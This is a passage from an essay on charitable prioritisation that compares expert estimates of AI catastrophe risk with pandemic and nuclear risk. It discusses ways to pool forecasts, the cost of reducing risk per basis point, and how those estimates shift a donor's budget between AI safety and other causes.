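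Other surveys also include permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose control to AI but may survive, so a donor who counts only deaths needs a lower probability than these surveys report.

The date matters as well. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about catastrophes directly caused by AI, again with a tenth of humanity as the threshold. The experts had to suppose that AI progress by 2030 is either slow, with AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, with AI matching or beating the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

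| Progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In both scenarios, half of the century's risk comes after 2050. If a grant pays for work that will be obsolete by then, the donor should use the 2050 column. The donor also needs a view on how fast AI will progress. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and rules out anything in between, would put the risk at 6% by 2100.

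The same experts put the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, at 62%. Such a disaster is a reasonable concern, but multiplying its probability by 8.2 billion lives would overstate the expected deaths.

Assumptions about safety work are harder to spot, because few survey questions state them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. On current trends, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. When they assumed that people take pragmatic precautions, only five stayed above 10%. (The 24 include things like inequality and unemployment, so none of these figures is a p for extinction, and they overlap too much to add up.)

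A donor needs to estimate the risk that will remain after the work that others will do anyway. Suppose the probability of AI catastrophe would be 20% with no further safety work, and other people's work will reduce it to 10%. A new grant can remove only part of the remaining 10%. Using 20% would double the grant's estimated value by crediting it with some of the risk reduction that others would have achieved without it.

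### The estimates since 2020

Several earlier calculations used Toby Ord's estimates from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and he meant these figures to show only the right order of magnitude. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he says nuclear risk has since risen because of the war in Ukraine and a likely new arms race. He sees changes in both directions for AI risk. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about human values, which is reassuring, but the world's largest companies are now racing to build more powerful systems.

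In the 2022 tournament, experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, both well below Ord's estimate. Part of the difference is that Ord's figure covers more than extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post whose author had put the risk of extinction from AI alone at 33%, considers whether there are reasons to doubt the results, such as poor incentives. The participants also finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

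Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed the views of the experts or the superforecasters. In the institute's follow-up, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics tried again to reach agreement. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity dies within some five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%.

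The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions were short-range, so the result is weak evidence about who is right on extinction. A donor who wants to defer to one group has to pick it for some other reason, and the choice changes the donor's probability of extinction from AI about eightfold.

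Even with rapid progress, the 2026 panel's median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, slightly less than the 12% from experts in the 2022 tournament. The comparison can't show which way expert opinion has moved, because the panels were different and the tournament deliberately recruited people who study existential risk.

Estimates seem to depend at least as much on who answers as on when. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% on one version of the question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% on a similar question, which the organisers of a debate at Harvard put to their audience before the speakers began. People who come to a debate about extinction are not a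 random sample. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the description of AI progress, which could lead people to leave safety efforts out of their estimates.

The wording of a question can greatly change forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for advanced AI moved by more than 69 years depending on whether the question described full automation of labour or machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person. Anyone who expects the relevant kind of AI only after 2100 will give a low p for this century, however dangerous they think it will be.

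AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group behind the researchers' survey, replies that misunderstandings have made the survey's methods look less robust than they are. The general finding that concern extends beyond a fringe does look robust. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. But this doesn't settle whether a donor should use 1% or 10%.

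### Turning many answers into one

The 5% from the researchers' survey is a median. The mean answer to the same question was 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean but not the median. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus showed a proportionally larger gap in 2019, with a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for human extinction by 2100.

Some forecasters prefer a third rule, the geometric mean of odds:

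1. Turn each probability into odds by dividing it by one minus itself, so that 10% becomes 1/9.
2. Multiply the odds of all n people together and take the nth root.
3. Turn the result back into a probability.

Under this rule, the steps from 0.01% to 0.1% and from 0.1% to 1% have almost equal importance. Five experts might, for example, put the risk at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
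|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 10.2% | 1% | 0.59% |
| The most worried expert moves from 40% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 0.99% |
| The least worried expert moves from 0.001% to 0.00001% | 10.2% | 1% | 0.24% |

Depending on the rule used to combine them, the same five people's estimates can therefore give a p of 10.2% or 0.59%, a 17-fold difference. The break-even p in the first section's worked example is 2.4%, so the AI grant is the better choice under the mean, but malaria nets are better under the other two rules.

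Real panels disagree even more than this one. In the 2022 tournament, one forecaster in twenty put the probability of extinction from AI below about one in a million, and one in twenty put it above 37%. These figures exclude seven people who answered exactly zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers, so anyone using that rule has to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result.

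A donor who maximises expected value has good reason to use the mean. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, and the grant removes the same share of the risk whichever one is right, then the grant's expected value equals its value at the mean p. The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts hold separate pieces of evidence, each of which should shift the odds. But Aird warns that many of the people in his database had seen each other's estimates, so they probably share much of their evidence.

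The mean gives careless answers too much influence. Someone who writes 50% because they have no idea adds as much to the mean as fifty people who think hard and write 1%. It seems best to use the mean for a small group whose judgement the donor has reason to trust, and the median for a large anonymous survey.

### AI against biosecurity

As in the longtermist comparison earlier, the loss cancels when a donor weighs AI against biosecurity. That leaves

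value of AI grant ÷ value of biosecurity grant = (AI risk ÷ pandemic risk) × (share of AI risk removed ÷ share of pandemic risk removed)

for grants of the same size. (It doesn't cancel exactly. A pandemic could kill a billion people and leave the rest to recover, and AI could leave everyone alive but permanently without power.)

Only the ratio of the two risks matters for the split between AI and biosecurity. A donor who thinks everyone exaggerates and divides every estimate by ten should keep the same split.

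Aird's database includes two more useful sets of estimates. One comes from experts at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The other comes from James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of Ord's book and offered much lower figures, but asked readers not to take them very seriously.

| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | AI ÷ pandemics | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
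| 2008 conference, extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 2.5 | 5 |
| Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3 | 100 |
| Tournament experts, extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 3 | 5.5 |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 38 | 5 |
| Fodor, next 100 years | 0.05% | 0.0002% | none | 250 | none |

(Fodor's AI figure is for existential catastrophe through one route, and his pandemic figure is for extinction.)

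The lowest estimates of AI risk come with the highest ratios of AI risk to pandemic risk. Fodor thinks Ord exaggerates the danger from AI 200 times over, and the danger from pandemics even more. To match an AI grant of the same size, a biosecurity grant would have to remove 250 times as large a share of its target risk on Fodor's numbers, compared with three times on Ord's. Someone very sceptical about AI risk can therefore have stronger grounds than Ord for preferring AI grants to biosecurity grants, at least if they want to prevent extinction.

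If AI safety and biosecurity were equally difficult and returns to spending were logarithmic, a funder acting alone would split its money in the same ratio as the risks, which is 3 to 1 for someone who agrees with Ord or the tournament experts. Coefficient Giving's ratio in 2025 was 5.4 to 1, which doesn't look unreasonable given the published numbers. It might think AI is more than three times as dangerous as pandemics, or that AI risk is more tractable, or it might expect governments to cover more of the biosecurity work.

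In the nuclear column, Ord's ratio of 100 is the outlier, at about 20 times the others, mainly because his estimate of nuclear risk is so low. Nuclear work has also lost funding. The MacArthur Foundation used to provide about 45% of philanthropic funding for nuclear peace and arms reduction, and Ord says the field lost experts after it withdrew. Even if the risk is small, some grants may still be cost-effective because the field has so little money.

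Rethink Priorities has to choose one of these splits for its cross-cause model, and it warns that small changes to the split can shift significant parts of the allocation. Suppose a donor assigns 70% of the total to AI, 20% to pandemics and 10% to nuclear war, then moves ten percentage points from AI to pandemics. AI's score falls by a seventh, biosecurity's rises by half, and the ratio between them falls from 3.5 to 2. When two funds start almost level, as the biosecurity and nuclear funds do in the model's walkthrough, a much smaller change can decide which gets the next $2 million.

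Ten points is a modest change by the standards of the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert attributed 67% of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. (The institute worked out each person's share first and then took the median. That's safer than dividing one median by another, because the median answers for AI and for all causes may come from different people.)

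### When AI helps to make the pathogen

If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus, the resulting catastrophe could be counted as both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe without any pathogen is 9%, the chance of an engineered pandemic without AI is 2%, and the chance of one in which AI was essential is 1%. An AI researcher might report a risk of 10% and a biologist 3%. Adding the two gives 13%, but this counts the 1% twice. If only one of the three events can happen, the total is 12%.

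A funder assessing a single grant can fairly count all the risk the grant would reduce, whether that risk is labelled AI or pandemics. Safeguards that stop an AI system from helping the terrorists would prevent that 1%, and good masks and air filters might too. But adding up the benefits of both grants can count the same attacks twice. If the safeguards would stop half of these attacks and the masks half of the rest, together they would stop 75%, not the 100% a funder would get by adding the two halves.

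A model that divides the total risk into shares can count the 1% overlap only once. Counting it under AI makes the ratio of AI to pandemics 10 to 2, and counting it under pandemics makes it 9 to 3. AI therefore looks either five times or three times as important, although the underlying estimates are the same. Counting what each kind of grant could prevent includes the overlap on both sides and gives 10 to 3, which seems the right ratio to use for a small grant to either cause.

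Experts disagree about how much AI risk overlaps with other risks. Ord argued a couple of years ago that the main constraint on bioterrorism is how few people want to do it. Language models increase the number of people who could, and so the chance that one of them wants to. In the 2026 panel's written comments, people who gave AI a large share of the total risk said it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI threats as substantial risks in their own right. The two groups may expect the same pandemics but count them under different causes.

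The panel's other answers are only indirect evidence about pathogens. When asked what might cause the smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, the forecasters most often named critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower. The experts in the MIT study were more worried. Even with precautions, they put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks. Neither group was asked how much an AI system improves a terrorist's chances of making a pandemic virus, which a donor would need to know to estimate the overlap between AI and pandemic risk.

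### Whether the estimates are too high

Thorstad has also written a long series arguing that longtermists exaggerate particular risks. He thinks Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. He also describes a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable", in which people argue that a mechanism scientists understand fairly well poses a high risk, then switch to one nobody understands when closer study shows that the first is unlikely to kill everyone.

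ÓhÉigeartaigh's review supports him. It finds robust evidence only for natural threats, whose chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year, based on how long humans have survived. For pandemics and AI, experts mostly have to rely on judgement. Even Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who wanted more money for biosecurity, thought an engineered agent was extremely unlikely to kill everyone.

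However, new mechanisms do turn up. In 2024, a year after Thorstad published his criticism, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. They fear that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants all at once. Thorstad could reply that this is another poorly understood danger, but it is harder to dismiss because the warning came from specialists who had studied it and decided to stop.

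Vasco Grilo goes much further than Thorstad in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*. He multiplies three numbers to estimate the yearly chance that nuclear war causes human extinction:

1. The chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war is 1.31% a year.
2. If that happens, the chance of a worldwide food shortage is 4.22%.
3. If there is a shortage, the chance that humanity dies out is one in a million.

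The product is about 5.5 × 10^-10. He then takes the geometric mean of this and a far lower figure based on the death tolls of past wars, and ends up with 5.9 × 10^-12, or 1 in 170 billion per year. Ord's figure is 1.7 million times as high. (The pooling rule matters here too, since an ordinary mean of Grilo's two numbers would be 47 times his answer.)

The third step is the weakest. Grilo gets one in a million from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That is the extinction risk in an ordinary year, and a year of global famine is presumably worse. He points out that Luke Oman, a co-author of research on nuclear winter, guessed between 0.001% and 0.01% for a very severe nuclear winter, and that a milder one should be less dangerous. But Oman's guess is still 10 to 100 times Grilo's estimate, so it offers little support for it.

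A more general objection is that any model this confident might be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that Grilo's model fails and the true risk is one in a million per year, that possibility alone adds 10^-8 to the expected annual risk, which is 1,700 times his estimate. Grilo accepts that unlikely results deserve suspicion, but he thinks historical data imply that extinction through war is astronomically unlikely, and that unknown factors could push the risk down as easily as up. The second point doesn't justify his estimate, because if the true risk is equally likely to be 1,000 times higher or lower, the average is still about 500 times his figure.

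Grilo has a better argument about how people choose numbers. When they don't understand a process, they tend to answer somewhere between 1% and 99%, since that range covers nearly the whole scale. But the true figure could have any number of zeros after the decimal point, so moderate guesses could be far too high. This is a good reason to distrust a survey median of 5%, but it doesn't supply a better number. Grilo's own figure for extinction from AI is 0.001% a year, about a hundredth of Ord's. He starts again from the lifespan of mammal species, then raises the result by a guessed factor of ten because new species sometimes drive out old ones and AI might resemble a new species.

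Grilo's scepticism makes AI look better in comparison. He estimates that AI is 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, whereas Ord's ratio is 100, and he advises donors who care about extinction to fund AI work instead of nuclear work. Adding the 1% allowance for model error to both risks would cut his ratio to about 1,000. His advice would still hold, but it also relied on the AI field being small, with $114 million of spending in 2023 against roughly $4 billion on nuclear risk. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit almost nine times that $114 million in 2026.

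He still sees promise in nuclear work for donors who count present lives. After cutting another group's estimate by 99%, he guesses that lobbying for smaller arsenals is about 50 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, a figure that doesn't involve extinction.

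## How much of the risk a grant removes

Two donors who agree that the risk of AI catastrophe is 10% can still disagree a thousandfold about the value of an AI grant, because its value also depends on how much of that risk it removes. Funders often express this as the cost of reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). In the worked example, $100 million removes a tenth of a basis point when p is 10%, so removing a full basis point costs $1 billion.

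For a donor who counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive, removing one basis point of risk is worth 820,000 lives. At $5,000 per life, saving that many people with malaria nets would cost $4.1 billion. AI grants are therefore the better buy for this donor if they remove a basis point of risk for less than that.

### Prices and willingness to pay

Sempere (2026) collected many of the published figures and added three of his own in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which he had written a few years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive. He thinks people have confused what a basis point of risk reduction is worth with what it costs. For example, good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy some for less than $500, so paying $6,000 would have been silly.

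A 2021 forum thread asked how much money people would pay to remove a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. One answer was $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the grants then available. Another was $3.5 billion, the cost of saving 700,000 people (0.01% of 7 billion) at $5,000 each. Sempere's answer at the time was over $70 billion, because he also counted future years, discounted at 5% a year. The second and third answers don't estimate what grants achieve. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* uses the median of a larger collection of funding bars, about $460 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed.

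Open Philanthropy estimated the value of its "last dollar", the least valuable grant it would ever expect to make. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, gave the figure as $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point of risk removed. The figure was based on spending on research to speed up the response to new pathogens. She called it conservative and thought AI work was more cost-effective. At that price, saving each present life costs about $24,400, so a donor who ignores future generations would do better to buy malaria nets. Sempere interprets the figure as the threshold at which reducing risk becomes more cost-effective than global health work, and thinks a funder with a limited budget can find much cheaper ways to reduce risk.

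He calculates his own lowest threshold by dividing all the money available for reducing existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion when he wrote) by all the risk (7% to 30%). If spending everything removed the whole risk, each basis point would cost about $5.4 million, and he would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. This threshold rises as p falls. Someone who thinks the risk is a tenth as large should accept a price per basis point ten times higher, because there are a tenth as many basis points to remove with the same money.

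To set an upper limit on what to pay, Sempere imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. It would cost about $3 billion per basis point of risk removed, and he would reject anything more expensive. His limit happens to be close to the $4.1 billion per basis point at which AI grants and malaria nets save present lives at the same cost.

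He also estimates how much AI safety research has cost so far for the risk it has removed. He guesses that the whole field has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, using 300 to 10,000 people who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and had worked for 3 to 7 years. Dividing the cost by the effect gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed. SoGive suspected that the field had achieved more, with fewer people who had worked for less time, which would lower the cost per basis point. It also thought each person might have cost more, which would raise it.

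Laura Duffy's twelve hypothetical projects for Rethink Priorities can be converted into the same unit. The nine she considers at least possible cost between about $140 million and $5 billion per basis point, and the three implausible ones between $1.8 million and $18 million. She gave a project one point for each favourable assumption about its chance of having an effect, its chance of doing good and the size of any backfire, plus up to eight points for how much risk it removed, and judged it implausible if it reached six points. Removing 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion was already outside the range researchers in the field had suggested.

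| Figure | Basis | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, lowest threshold | all available money divided by all the risk | $1.5 million to $13 million |
| Sempere, AI safety research | cost of the field divided by a guess at its effect | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| Forum answer, available grants | gut feeling | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Rethink Priorities, nine possible projects | invented projects | $140 million to $5 billion |
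| Median of collected funding bars | individual funders' and researchers' judgements | $460 million |
| Forum answer, present lives | price of saving lives through global health | $3.5 billion |
| Sempere, ceiling | an enormous project that removes all the risk | $400 million to $23 billion |
| Open Philanthropy, last dollar | research on responding to new pathogens | $20 billion |

The figures in the table span about four orders of magnitude. Only the rows on AI safety research and Duffy's projects are meant to describe what projects achieve, and even those range from $1.8 million to $5 billion, a factor of about 2,800. By comparison, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament was about eight times the superforecasters'. Individual estimates of p vary far more than that, but a donor has at least as much reason to be unsure about tractability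 as about p.

Models of much larger programmes imply even higher costs for each basis point of risk removed. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme costs $8 billion to $40 billion per basis point. Jones's baseline implies about $900 billion per basis point even for the first $100 million spent, though he chose his numbers to describe spending by an entire economy.

A single model can also give very different prices, depending on how its results are averaged. In Sempere's model of AI safety research, the median cost is $27 million per basis point and the mean is $94 billion. The mean is so high because the field achieves almost nothing in a few of the simulations, which makes each basis point extremely expensive. A donor who wants the largest expected reduction should instead average the number of basis points each dollar buys, which gives a price of about $7.4 million per basis point.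 That figure relies heavily on the most favorable simulations, and a donor who distrusts them would do better to use the median.

Mistakes are hard to notice when plausible answers are this far apart. Sempere's list includes a Rethink Priorities example in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%. He gives the cost as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% is an absolute reduction, the cost should be $133 million to $333 million per basis point. If it is a share of a 10% risk, the cost is ten times that.

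### When the risk is already high

The price of removing one basis point of risk depends on p. Greaves and MacAskill's assumption about AI grants comes to $10 billion per basis point at their risk of 0.1%, but only $100 million at a risk of 10%. Lifland's calculation for nuclear war in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* also depends on the level of risk. He knew of no estimate of what nuclear grants achieve, so he used one from biosecurity, in which $25 billion removes 1% of the risk. With a 40% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people, this costs $1,250 per life saved, but with a 4% chance it would cost $12,500.

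The assumption that a grant removes a fixed share of the risk is reasonable when p is small, but strange when p is close to 100%. If p is 1%, removing a hundredth of it raises humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 99.01%. If p is 99%, the same grant roughly doubles the chance of survival, from 1% to about 2%, which sounds much harder to do.

One way to avoid this is to suppose that AI safety has some unknown difficulty, and that a catastrophe happens if the difficulty exceeds the effort people put in. The possible difficulties follow a bell-shaped curve, with most near the middle and a few very easy or very hard. If current effort is near the middle, a little more has a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe. Extra effort is less likely to help if p is 1%, because current effort is already enough in nearly every case, or if p is 99%, because the problem is probably too hard for a little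 more effort to be enough.

For one common bell-shaped curve, the logistic, each extra unit of effort lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The odds of catastrophe are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number.
2. A grant lowers the log-odds by a small fixed amount, d.
3. When the log-odds change slightly, p changes by p(1 − p) times as much, so the grant lowers p by about d × p(1 − p).

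The grant therefore removes a share of the risk equal to d × (1 − p). This share barely changes while p is small, but it shrinks towards zero as p approaches 100%. The next table sets d so that the $100 million grant removes 0.01% of a 10% risk, as in the worked example.

| Risk level (p) | p(1 − p) | Cost per life, log-odds model | Cost per life, fixed share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | $110,000 | $122,000 |
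| 1% | 0.0099 | $11,100 | $12,200 |
| 10% | 0.09 | $1,220 | $1,220 |
| 50% | 0.25 | $440 | $244 |
| 90% | 0.09 | $1,220 | $136 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | $11,100 | $123 |

Raising p from 1% to 10% makes the grant about nine times as valuable, almost the same as in the simpler formula. Raising p from 10% to 90% does not change the grant's value, and raising it from 50% to 99% divides that value by about 25. Malaria nets are now the better buy if p is below about 2.2% or above about 97.8%. At Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9%, the grant would therefore be as poor a use of money as at 0.1%.

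Another advantage of the log-odds model is that people who disagree about p may still agree on how far a grant shifts the log-odds. But the model is only an assumption. A grant would lose value even faster at extreme risks if the curve had thinner tails, and more slowly if it had fatter ones.

A grant removes the most risk when the outcome is most uncertain. Thornley similarly argues in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* that one person's efforts can matter because the situation is unsettled and almost anyone can reach a president or the head of an AI company through about four acquaintances.

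A very high p also lowers the value of preventing other extinction risks. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing everyone in 2030, and AI might do so in 2040. If the AI risk is 10%, preventing the pandemic raises humanity's chance of surviving both by 0.9 percentage points. If the AI risk is 90%, it raises that chance by only 0.1 points. In the log-odds model, the AI grant lowers the AI risk by the same amount in both cases, so a longtermist who revises p from 10% to 90% should find AI about nine times as attractive relative to biosecurity.

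### Why the risk is high

There is a good argument that a high risk should make donors more hopeful about grants. The risk may be high because hardly anyone has worked on the problem, in which case plenty of useful work should remain.

Nobody has measured how much risk AI safety spending removes, but suppose that each doubling of total spending to date removes 5% of the remaining risk. If the field has spent $500 million so far, a $100 million grant is about a quarter of a doubling and removes 1.3% of the risk. If the field has already spent $10 billion, the same grant removes only 0.07%, about one-eighteenth as much. In the log-odds model, raising p from 50% to 90% reduces a grant's value by a factor of less than three. A donor who thinks the risk is 90% mainly because the field is neglected could therefore have better opportunities than one who puts it at 50% after decades of well-funded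 research.

A donor might instead think p is high because researchers have tried the obvious methods and they failed, in which case further grants will probably achieve less. Another donor might think p is high because AI companies respond to every improvement in safety by building something more dangerous. That donor should expect more safety research to do little to reduce the risk, and should consider grants for regulation or international agreements.

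So a donor who raises p after reading alarming news should also consider what the news implies about tractability. News that companies have cut their safety teams suggests that a grant could pay for work that is going undone. News that a well-funded research programme has failed also raises p, but it makes funding more of the same research less attractive. The donor can't tell from p alone which of these has happened, and most surveys collect only estimates of p.

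### What more money buys

Any estimate of cost per basis point holds only at a particular level of funding. Sempere points out that his benchmark would be out of date if another billionaire paid for every plausible project in technical AI safety.

AI safety has received much more money since people made most of these estimates. Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic Ventures and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expect to give $1.1 billion or more in 2026, roughly ten times Vasco Grilo's figure for the whole field in 2023, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. If returns are logarithmic, the last dollar now does a tenth as much good as it did then. If ten times the money does twice the good, as in Karnofsky's ratio, the last dollar does a fifth as much. If removing a basis point of risk cost $100 million at the margin in 2023, it would now cost $500 million to $1 billion.

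The true fall is probably smaller, because the field now has more trained researchers and more organisations that can use a large grant, and researchers have much more to study in today's AI systems. But the number of good projects would have to grow very fast to keep up with a tenfold increase in money.

People with shares in AI companies could add much more funding. How much they give will depend on share prices, when they can sell and how many of them care about AI safety. For example, if they gave an extra $5 billion a year, the last dollar would do roughly a fifth to a third as much good as it does in 2026. A donor who expects this has reason to give sooner, or to fund work that helps the field use more money well later, such as training researchers and starting new organisations.

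In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most of its new longtermist funding commitments. Meta's share price had fallen, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose associated funders had supported the same causes, had collapsed. Karnofsky's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) describes how Open Philanthropy set a new standard for these grants.

Open Philanthropy staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from the FTX-associated funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a large grant into parts, since the first $1 million might do much more than the next. They then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years, and chose a cut-off that left some room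 for growth.

About 40% of the money from those 18 months had gone to grants that clearly met the new standard, and another 30% to grants that would now qualify only under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% of the money would still be granted. He stressed that the rest weren't bad grants. Nobody had revised p, but the standard had risen because there was less money and more competition for it.

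As AI safety funding grows, some projects that missed the cut-off in 2023 may be worth funding in 2026. A new donor's money will tend to go to projects like those, since the best ones get funded first. An average over all AI safety work would then overstate how much risk the new donor's grants would remove.

Karnofsky agreed that, in theory, a funder should estimate the good each grant does per dollar, perhaps as a reduction in the probability of catastrophe. He had tried this and seen others try, but he never found the results convincing enough to override less formal methods. This seems to me the best reason for caution about every price in the table, because the biggest funder in the field had access to the grant proposals, the grantees and the staff who knew them best, and still didn't trust any such estimate enough to act on it.

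### What could narrow the range

Nobody can run a randomised trial on extinction, because there is only one world to test. The nearest practical substitute is to measure an intermediate outcome. For example, researchers could compare the later careers of people who narrowly won a place on an AI safety fellowship with those of people who narrowly missed one. Sempere thinks this might work if several years of fellows are combined. Most other projects offer too few cases, and even for fellowships, researchers would still have to guess how much risk a career removes.

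Sempere's model of AI safety research uses a 33-fold range for the number of people in the field, and a careful headcount could remove most of that uncertainty at fairly low cost. Suppose it found 1,000 people who cost $110,000 a year and had worked for five years on average. The field would have cost $550 million, and a basis point of risk reduction would cost between $2.75 million and $550 million. All of the remaining 200-fold range comes from the guess about what those people achieved.

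Evaluating past grants could narrow that guess a little. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* has a public impact report for 2025, which covers its grants for diplomacy, research and the capacity to reduce risk. In October 2026 the fund gave $100,000 towards a series of dialogues on AI and nuclear weapons, meant to produce recommendations for the United Nations. An evaluator could later check whether the meetings took place and whether any government adopted the recommendations. If no government did, the grant probably removed very little risk, but even if several did, the evaluator would still have to judge how much the grant changed the chance of nuclear war.

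Other records are less public. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and offers its report on those grants to people considering donating over $100,000. Several commenters asked Open Philanthropy to publish its 2023 ranking of grants, as GiveWell does with much of its reasoning. A few grantees, including Rethink Priorities, volunteered to have their positions revealed, but others worried that readers would mistake a judgement about one grant for a judgement about the whole organisation. The ranking was also done quickly, and one commenter suggested treating each grant's tier as accurate only to within one tier.

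An old ranking of grants could still be useful if different people ranked the same grants several years later without seeing it. If the two rankings differed greatly, donors would learn that grantmakers can't reliably pick the better projects in advance. If the rankings were similar, donors could trust the order more, although both groups might share the same mistaken ideas about what reduces risk.

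Sempere also suggests asking several respected people for estimates, then letting them read each other's reasons and revise. This may not bring their estimates much closer together, since four months of discussion hardly moved either group in the 2022 tournament. People might find it easier to agree on which of two AI grants is better than on how many basis points of risk either one removes. A ranking would be enough for a funder with a fixed AI budget, but a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets also needs the number of basis points.

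## What a tenfold change in the estimate does to a budget

If a donor lowers their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe from 10% to 1%, and grants still remove the same share of the risk, AI work becomes a tenth as valuable. How much the donor should then cut AI funding depends on the rule they use to divide the budget. Under several common rules, they should not cut it at all.

| How the donor divides the money | AI share at p = 10% | AI share at p = 1% |
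|---|---|---|
| All to the best cause: AI or malaria nets, counting present lives | 100% | 0% |
| All to the best cause: AI or nets, counting 10^14 future people | 100% | 100% |
| All to the best cause: AI or cage-free campaigns, higher weight for hens | 0% | 0% |
| Diminishing returns, η = 0.5 | 50% | 1% |
| Diminishing returns, η = 0.7 | 50% | 4% |
| Diminishing returns, η = 1 | 50% | 9% |
| Diminishing returns, η = 2 | 50% | 24% |
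| Fixed catastrophic-risk budget, shared by AI and biosecurity | 84% | 35% |
| Summed scores with astronomical stakes: AI or global health | 100% | 100% |
| Summed scores in the Donor Compass walkthrough, all funds | 0% | 0% |
| Each worldview spends its own share, and one with 20% credence switches from AI to nets | 20% | 0% |

(η, explained below, measures how quickly returns fall as a cause gets more money.)

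A donor who gives everything to the best cause changes the budget only when p crosses the break-even level. In the worked example that level is about 2.4%, so a fall from 10% to 3% changes nothing, while a fall from 2.5% to 2.3% moves the whole budget out of AI. Counting future generations puts the break-even level far below 1%. Giving hens the higher of Duffy's two weights puts it at 96%, so AI gets nothing at any of these estimates.

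The effect of a tenfold change also depends on the starting estimate. In the log-odds model, lowering the estimate from 90% to 9% makes an AI grant only about 9% less valuable.

### How quickly returns fall

A donor who expects diminishing returns shouldn't move all their money out of AI at once, because each dollar withdrawn raises the value of the next dollar spent there. A simple formula shows where to stop. Suppose the last dollar given to a cause does good equal to S × x^(−η), where S is the cause's scale (with tractability held fixed), x is the money the cause receives, and η is how steeply returns fall.

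1. The last dollar to AI does S_AI × x_AI^(−η) of good, and the last dollar to the rival does S_rival × x_rival^(−η).
2. The donor moves money until the two are equal.
3. Rearranging gives x_AI ÷ x_rival = (S_AI ÷ S_rival)^(1/η).

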